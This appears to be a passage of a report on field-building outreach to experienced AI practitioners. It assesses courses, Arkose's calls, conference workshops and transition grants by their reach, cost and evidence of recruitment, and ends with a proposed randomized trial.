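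If conference prestige attracts experienced people, professors should apply to FAR.AI more often than to METR, which pays better but relies more on reports. Neither organization publishes application figures. Google DeepMind attracts many veterans, but the effect of its prestige is hard to separate from that of its high pay and enormous computing power. The AI Security Institute's standing as part of a government is similarly hard to separate from its early access to models.

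The years since 2023 are a better test of whether prestige draws experienced practitioners to safety work. Safety's share of papers at the three main conferences rose more than fivefold between 2023 and 2026. Transformer reported that applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years, but most applicants were early in their careers. The number at doctoral level grew only from about 240 to 360 between the sixth and ninth intakes, and employers emphasized the shortage of senior people more in late 2025 than in early 2024.

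If prestige had been the main obstacle, such a large change should have produced a visible increase in experienced applicants. Hiring managers don't describe one, though more veterans may have applied without employers noticing, because the number of jobs grew too. Professors seem to have responded by starting safety projects at their universities. The subject's new respectability may even give them a reason not to apply to a nonprofit, since they can now do the work, publish it and keep tenure.

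Low prestige very likely kept many academics out of alignment research before 2023 (about 85% confidence). It probably still deters some professors from joining organizations that rarely publish papers (about 70%). It is very unlikely to be the main reason experienced practitioners rarely apply to AI safety organizations now (about 3%). The subject has become respectable, but the shortage of experienced applicants continues, and engineers never depended much on academic opinion.

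## Courses, one-to-one calls and conference workshops aimed at practitioners

Several organizations have sought out experienced practitioners instead of waiting for them to apply. They have offered courses for people who don't know the research, one-to-one calls for people who can't see where they would fit, and workshops where researchers can meet respected colleagues who take AI risk seriously. Most organizers asked participants how they felt afterwards, but hardly any counted how many applied for a job.

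### Courses

BlueDot Impact's courses are the easiest to combine with a job. *Technical AI Safety* is a free online course that takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks. In each of its six units, participants read and write for two to three hours, then join a two-hour discussion with about eight others. They learn about alignment, interpretability, control and evaluations (tests of what models can do). The course is for researchers, engineers who want to move into safety work, and promising people early in their careers. BlueDot's *AGI Strategy* is a 25-hour introductory course, partly for experts in fields such as engineering and security who want to redirect their skills.

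BlueDot Impact reports that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. It has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 and says hundreds of them now work on making AI go well. A quarter of 10,000 would be 2,500, so the 25% probably describes a smaller group of graduates or a wider range of jobs. Some graduates would also have found the same job without the course. BlueDot doesn't break these figures down by experience, so we can't tell how many experienced practitioners it has helped.

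ARENA runs a five-week, full-time course in London. It begins with an optional week on the basics of neural networks, followed by a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations, and then a final project. The course suits a good programmer who has never trained a model. An experienced machine-learning engineer would probably skip the first week. According to ARENA, only two participants did so in mid-2026, compared with six in January, so the mid-2026 course probably included few such engineers.

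ARENA's last four courses have also included few experienced software engineers of any kind.

| ARENA course | Applications | Participants | At least a year as a professional software engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | About 330 | 28 | 5 |
| Sixth | About 280 | 27 | 6 |
| Seventh (January 2026) | About 370 | 29 | 7 |
| Eighth (May 2026) | 571 | 26 | 4 |

Applications to ARENA rose by more than half between its last two courses, while the number of experienced engineers taking part fell. Because ARENA chooses its participants, this drop doesn't show that fewer engineers applied. The eighth course drew more heavily on academics, including people from epidemiology and particle physics.

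When the course ended, six of the 26 participants had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up, but all six had received their offers before it began. Another six were in the middle of a hiring process, two of them as a direct result of attending ARENA. At the end of the January course, ARENA counted four participants in hiring processes, one of them as a result of the course. These numbers are small, but few other organizers report anything this close to a count of applications.

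The Center for AI Safety's machine-learning safety course is less relevant to experienced practitioners because it was for undergraduates, according to *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*.

### What researchers like to read

*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* reports a 2022 study in which Vael Gates and Collin Burns had about 28 researchers rate eight introductory texts and talks on AI safety. They picked the researchers at random from people who had published at the three main machine-learning conferences. Each researcher went through all eight items, which took about three and a half hours, and scored each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, agreed with it and learned from it.

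Jacob Steinhardt's posts were the overall favorite, followed closely by a talk by Gates about the 97 interviews with AI researchers. The researchers complained that some of the material was too philosophical, too speculative or too focused on fear. They wanted to see more evidence from experiments and hear from people who do AI research.

Small differences in the ranking mean little. Steinhardt's item averaged 5.7 for how much people liked it, and Gates's averaged 5.4. One reader of *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* calculated that a gap this large would appear about 29% of the time even if researchers in general liked the two equally. Everyone also received the items in the same order, which could have affected the scores, but tiredness doesn't explain the result because Gates's 45-minute talk came near the end and still did well.

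The researchers could also see who had written each item, so some may have been rating a machine-learning professor's reputation as well as the argument. Some may also have been polite about Gates's talk because Gates was running the study.

Another reader pointed out that the two least popular items were perhaps the most direct about existential risk. A gentler text may persuade more researchers to work on safety but lead them to problems that matter less for preventing a catastrophe. This drawback would concern an alignment nonprofit more than a team that works on criminal misuse. The scores measure what researchers enjoyed and agreed with, which may be only weakly related to whether they would apply for a job.

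### How Arkose's calls worked

After the 97 interviews, Gates founded Arkose to speak to researchers individually. Unlike a course, a call lets the caller suggest a problem or job that suits that particular researcher. This should be most useful to academics who accept the risk but can't see how their specialty is relevant.

Arkose held 311 calls between December 2023 and June 2025, averaging 37 minutes. On these calls, Arkose introduced catastrophic risks from AI, related safety research to the practitioner's own field, and suggested specific jobs, grants or reading. 96% of the people it spoke to had only one call, but Arkose could also introduce them to one of 41 experts, and 114 people set goals for a later check-in. Six weeks later, Arkose asked people about the expert introductions. Nine of the 14 who replied had spoken to the expert, and all nine found the conversation valuable.

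To find people to call, Arkose emailed between 200 and 500 practitioners a week, with an overall response rate of 2.3%. At 200 a week for 18 months, it would have sent about 15,600 invitations and received about 360 replies, but emails to conference authors led to only 179 calls. Either about half of the people who replied never had a call, or Arkose sent fewer emails in some weeks.

The response rate to Arkose's emails also fell from 2.9% to 1.7% after Victoria Brook replaced Gates as director in mid-2024. Arkose said this was because it had written to the most promising people first, and because Brook's British working hours meant that Americans could only book calls in the morning. A second caller in the United States could fix the scheduling problem, but the shrinking supply of promising people to contact is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to repeat the project on a larger scale.

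The calls didn't seem to get worse when the director changed. Of the 38 people who gave feedback after calls with Brook, 76% said the call had sped up their involvement in AI safety, compared with 79% after calls with Gates. Brook's background was in medicine and neuroscience, so the person giving the calls may not need to be a machine-learning researcher, even though the researchers who rated the readings wanted to hear from one.

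### What the feedback shows

By the time it closed, Arkose had immediate feedback from 52% of the 311 people it called, and 78% of those who responded, or about 126 people, said the call had accelerated their involvement. The share among everyone called could be anywhere from 41%, if none of the others would have said this, to 89%, if all of them would have. People who enjoyed a call are probably more likely to fill in a form about it, so the true share is probably below 78%.

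Most of the reported speed-ups were short. Arkose published details for the first 86 people who answered the question.

| Reported effect of the call | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sped up involvement by up to three months | 53 | 62% |
| Sped up involvement by three to 12 months | 12 | 14% |
| Changed direction significantly | 3 | 3% |
| None of these | 18 | 21% |

Arkose considered it a great outcome to speed up a professor's involvement by one to three months. But "involvement" can also mean reading a few papers, and someone who starts reading two months sooner has not contributed two months of research. If a call did produce two extra months of a senior researcher's work on safety, it would be a bargain, since Arkose put the cost of a call at about $1,000 and FAR.AI would pay about $33,000 for two months of a senior engineer's time at the middle of its salary range.

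The 78% also doesn't count applications. The only data we have on those come from a form that Arkose sent out six months after each call. By the time Arkose had called 223 people, 12 had returned the form. Five of the 12 had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. The calls led about 2% of the 223 to apply if nobody else did, or 42% if everyone else applied at the same rate as the 12. The true figure is probably much closer to 2%, because people with something to report are more likely to reply, and some of the calls were too recent to have had much effect.

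Arkose's cost per applicant is just as uncertain. At $1,000 a call, the 223 calls cost $223,000, or about $45,000 for each of the five known applicants. If 42% of the calls led to an application, the cost would be about $2,400 each. If one applicant in ten gets a job, a hire would cost between $24,000 and $450,000. METR once offered $21,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate, so only the bottom of this range looks like a normal price for finding someone.

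Even an estimate of $1,000 a call may be too low. Arkose had received $693,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and if it spent nearly all of that, the 311 calls cost about $2,200 each. But the money also paid for starting the organization and for a website with reading lists, job openings and a database of researchers, which people could use without a call.

We also can't treat the feedback as an estimate of the calls' effect. People had to compare what they plan to do with what they would have done without the call, which they can only guess. Someone who agrees to talk about AI safety with a stranger is probably already curious, and may have been about to look for a job anyway. People also tend to rate free help generously. In the earlier interviews, none of the researchers who expressed interest in alignment research and answered the follow-up email had done anything new at work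 five months later.

The case of Brad Knox, a research associate professor of computer science, shows how hard it is to credit one kind of outreach. In a testimonial for Arkose, he says he had already realized that his research vision resembled that of people in alignment, but needed help understanding their community and its funding. He credits Arkose's calls with an "immense" effect. He has also praised FAR.AI's Alignment Workshop as the most productive academic event he had attended for the time it took. Each organizer could reasonably count him as a success, but neither could show what would have happened without its outreach.

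### Why Arkose closed

Over its last year, Arkose applied to every major funder of this kind of work and several minor ones. In its final appeal, for $200,000, it reported that several funders had described it as close to their bar for funding. Otherwise it received little feedback and often none. With its money running out, it decided to close rather than redesign its program to suit funders without knowing why they had turned it down.

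When asked why funders had turned it down, Arkose said they might worry that a bad approach could make senior people less interested, but stressed that this was only a guess. One reader thought Arkose filled a gap that no other organization did, and that the published data suggested it was doing a good job.

Arkose's earlier funding application suggests other possible reasons. Arkose admitted that its model might not meet funders' standards even if it worked well, because changing research direction mid-career is hard and a single call may not be enough. It also thought that AI safety might already have enough researchers, in which case it would concentrate on academics, who can work on safety without getting one of the field's competitive jobs. A funder who agreed with either point could reject Arkose without believing that its calls did harm. A funder might also have wanted better evidence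 than 12 replies to a form, though Arkose shared some results only privately to protect the people it had called.

Grantmakers were also short of time, which may have hurt a small organization that needed a close look. Arkose's closure is therefore only weak evidence that calls don't work.

### Workshops at machine-learning conferences

Large machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS include workshops on particular subjects, where researchers present papers and meet others who share their interests. A safety workshop at NeurIPS reaches people who would not visit LessWrong, and lets them try the subject without leaving their field or damaging their reputation.

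The Center for AI Safety ran the ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS in 2022. Researchers could win awards for adding an analysis of existential risk to the appendix of their paper, which gave them a reason to think about how their existing work related to that risk. In a cost model built for the Center, the workshop's budget is about $110,000, nearly all of it for prizes, and the cost per participant is roughly $200, which implies about 550 participants. An informal safety social at the same conference cost about $15 per person.

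The model estimates the benefit in "quality-adjusted research years", which weight some researchers and subjects more heavily than others. By this measure, the workshop produced about 20 times as much safety research per dollar as paying a talented scientist to work on safety for a year. The estimate is so high because the workshop is cheap and the model assumes a small but lasting change in what each participant works on. For example, if 500 researchers each spend 1% more of a 30-year career on safety, that adds 150 years of research, while 0.01% more adds a year and a half.

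No one has measured that change, so the result mostly reflects the assumption. The estimates are offered as a starting point for discussion. In the model, a professor's time is worth a hundred times an engineer's, and entering one safety competition doesn't change what engineers work on at all. Those assumptions may be reasonable for an organization that wants more papers, but many of the people safety employers lack are engineers.

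Later workshops have covered narrower subjects. Longterm Wiki's *International Conference on Machine Learning — AI Governance Workshop* records a grant of $12,545 for a workshop on technical AI governance at ICML in Vancouver. AI Safety Tracker lists a workshop on mechanistic interpretability at ICML in 2026. These workshops probably do less to introduce newcomers to AI safety than general safety workshops do, since researchers who attend one on interpretability are already interested in interpretability. The narrower workshops may be better at keeping those researchers in the field. There seems to be no published count of how many participants in any of these workshops later applied for a safety job.

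### FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops

The Alignment Workshops are separate events for people the organizers choose. Researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and two universities organized the first, in San Francisco in February 2023. According to *Alignment Workshop Talks*, 80 leading machine-learning researchers attended, and the talks ranged from very concrete to highly speculative, with plenty of interruptions and debate. Like the May 2023 statement on extinction risk, the event could show privately worried researchers that colleagues they respected shared their worries.

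FAR.AI has since run the series, often just before a big conference so that researchers are already in town. *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (2024) reports 149 participants in New Orleans in December 2023 and more than 500 guests at an evening social. *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024) reports 160 attendees, and *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports more than 300. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* reports that more than 200 people, including policymakers, attended in March 2026. The latest event took place in Seoul that July.

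Discussions at the workshop are off the record by default, according to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*. This could make it easier for a senior researcher to admit to being worried or unconvinced about AI risk without being quoted publicly.

Workshop places are hard to get, even for people already in AI safety. Lim estimates in *My First AI Safety Workshop* that the organizers of the London event invited roughly 15% of those who applied from one AI safety fellowship, or about four people. Participants could arrange private meetings through an app, and Lim had three or four a day. A newcomer from industry could learn a lot about possible jobs from that many meetings.

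How well the workshops recruit people from outside the field, though, depends on how many participants are new to it, and FAR.AI doesn't seem to publish that number. In San Diego, staff of frontier companies, the AI Security Institute or Apollo Research gave five of the seven main talks on the first day. An event can be excellent for people who already work on safety but bring in hardly anyone new. A one-day workshop in September 2026, described in *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop*, was closer to what academics say they need, because it aimed to show professors, postdocs and doctoral students promising problems to work on.

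FAR.AI's evidence of impact consists mostly of praise. Its page on the New Orleans workshop calls it "a catalyst that brought AI alignment into the mainstream", but the workshop took place in the same year as the statement on extinction risk and the spread of ChatGPT, either of which probably did more. Its *Events* page quotes enthusiastic participants, including the head of safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, who already worked in the field and so didn't need to be recruited.

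Following up with participants is not especially difficult. Wache surveyed participants four months after an AI safety retreat, and 36 of about 67 replied. Twenty-six had made useful connections, seven had started research collaborations, and one had quit a job to move into AI safety. At that rate of one career change per 67 participants, a workshop with 300 participants would produce four or five. That would be a useful addition to a field that needs only a few dozen experienced people a year, provided they were experienced and wouldn't have moved anyway.

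### Grants for the months in between

Someone who decides to change careers after a course or workshop may need money while they retrain. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* offers $20,000 to $200,000. The application takes about 45 minutes and a decision takes about two weeks, which is much quicker than most hiring in the field. But applicants must commit to the transition full time and can't keep even a part-time job. BlueDot also looks for concrete steps applicants have already taken, so the grants mainly help people who have already decided to switch careers.

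Even with a grant of about average size, an engineer earning $300,000 a year would give up roughly $90,000 in pay over six months, with no guarantee of a job afterwards. Some experienced engineers with savings might accept this, but most would presumably prefer to apply for jobs while still employed.

*Career development and transition funding* lists people Coefficient Giving would consider funding, including a professor who wants a one-year sabbatical to explore AI safety and a former senior machine-learning engineer who wants six months to study and look into jobs. The terms suit professors better, because a professor on sabbatical would still have a job at the end of the year.

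None of the four past recipients whom Coefficient profiles was an experienced machine-learning practitioner at the time. The closest was Alexandra Souly, a software engineer who worked on cloud automation at Microsoft. She took BlueDot's introductory course, then used a grant to leave Microsoft and take a master's degree in machine learning. After an internship at Berkeley, she joined the AI Security Institute, where she now tests whether frontier models are misaligned. Her case shows that a course and a grant can work together, and that the move can take a long time for someone who has to learn machine learning first, though an experienced practitioner wouldn't need the master's degree. Neither BlueDot nor Coefficient appears to have published how many of its recipients got a job in the field.

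### Reach, depth and cost

Courses, calls and workshops differ enormously in how many people they reach and how much time they spend with each.

| Outreach | People | Time with each person | Rough cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, all courses since 2022 | Over 10,000 | 25–40 hours | Not published |
| ARENA, eighth course | 26 | Five weeks | Not published |
| Arkose, all calls | 311 | 37 minutes | $1,000–2,200 |
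| ML Safety Workshop, 2022 | About 550 (modeled) | Up to a day | $200 |
| Alignment Workshop, New Orleans | 149 | Two days | $1,100 |

The New Orleans figure is based on a $166,500 grant from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and would be higher if other donors also paid. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* records another $1.8 million over two years for FAR.AI's events and other outreach.

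Arkose's calls cost more than $1,600 per hour of conversation, compared with about $70 at the New Orleans workshop, but the cost of reaching someone new may be more similar. If only 50 of the 149 people in New Orleans were experienced practitioners who didn't already work on safety, the workshop would have cost about $3,300 for each of them. Arkose deliberately looked for people who knew little about AI safety, although some of those it called were doctoral students.

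BlueDot reaches by far the most people, and six weeks of evening study is feasible for an engineer with a family. However, people have to find the course and sign up, so it can't reach practitioners who have never heard of AI safety, though an email from Arkose could. The two would probably work better together, with a call to interest people and a course to follow.

Counting participants could also miss part of the benefit. One reader of *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* cared more about an event's ideas spreading through the attendees' profession than about recruiting people at the event. For example, a professor who attends a workshop and changes nothing may still mention it to a doctoral student who later joins METR, and nobody would trace that student's application back to the workshop.

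### Whether outreach can put people off

Poor outreach could put practitioners off. A professor who receives a badly informed email about AI wiping out humanity may decide that the field isn't serious, tell students so, and ignore a better invitation two years later. Arkose decided against growing quickly, partly because it didn't want AI safety to seem "junior or inexpert" to experienced people.

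Arkose knew of some people who had found their call actively unhelpful, but thought they were rare. Feedback forms are a poor way to check this, because someone annoyed by a call may not fill one in, and someone annoyed by an email invitation never receives one. If 2% of the roughly 15,600 invitations in the earlier calculation had each put someone off, that would be about 310 people, as many as Arkose ever spoke to.

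A polite email is unlikely to do that much damage, since professors delete unwanted invitations every day. In Field's experiment with four short texts about AI, average concern rose slightly afterwards, which gives no sign of a backlash. A bad call or an overheated talk could do more harm than a text because it takes more of a busy person's time. The risk seems to justify choosing callers and speakers carefully, but not avoiding senior people altogether (about 80% confidence).

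### How to measure the effect on applications

An organization that revived Arkose's calls could test whether they lead people to apply for safety jobs. If 300 experienced practitioners asked for a call, it could call 150 of them, chosen at random, immediately and the other 150 a year later. Just before the second group's calls, it would ask all 300 whether they had applied for a safety job. With their permission, it would also check employers' records, so that the result didn't depend on who replied. Because the groups were chosen at random, any large difference between them would probably be due to the calls.

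A trial of this size would have about a four in five chance of detecting the difference if 15% of those who had a call applied, compared with 5% of those who waited. It would probably miss a smaller increase, from 5% to 10%. Detecting that would take about 870 people, nearly three times as many as Arkose called in 18 months.

The same survey could ask both groups how seriously they take AI risk and whether they would consider a safety job. If people who had a call were less interested a year later than people still waiting for one, the worry that calls put people off would be justified. The organization could also test its emails by choosing at random which conference authors to invite, then having an unconnected researcher survey everyone on the original list.

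FAR.AI could run a similar trial without making anyone wait, because it already turns people away. It could choose most participants as usual and draw lots for the last 40 places among applicants it considers equally suitable. One workshop would be too small to show much, but after four, FAR.AI could compare the 160 people who won places with those who lost the draw.

At Arkose's estimate of $1,000 a call, the trial with 300 practitioners would cost about $300,000, plus the cost of the survey. That is roughly what Arkose needed to run for a year.
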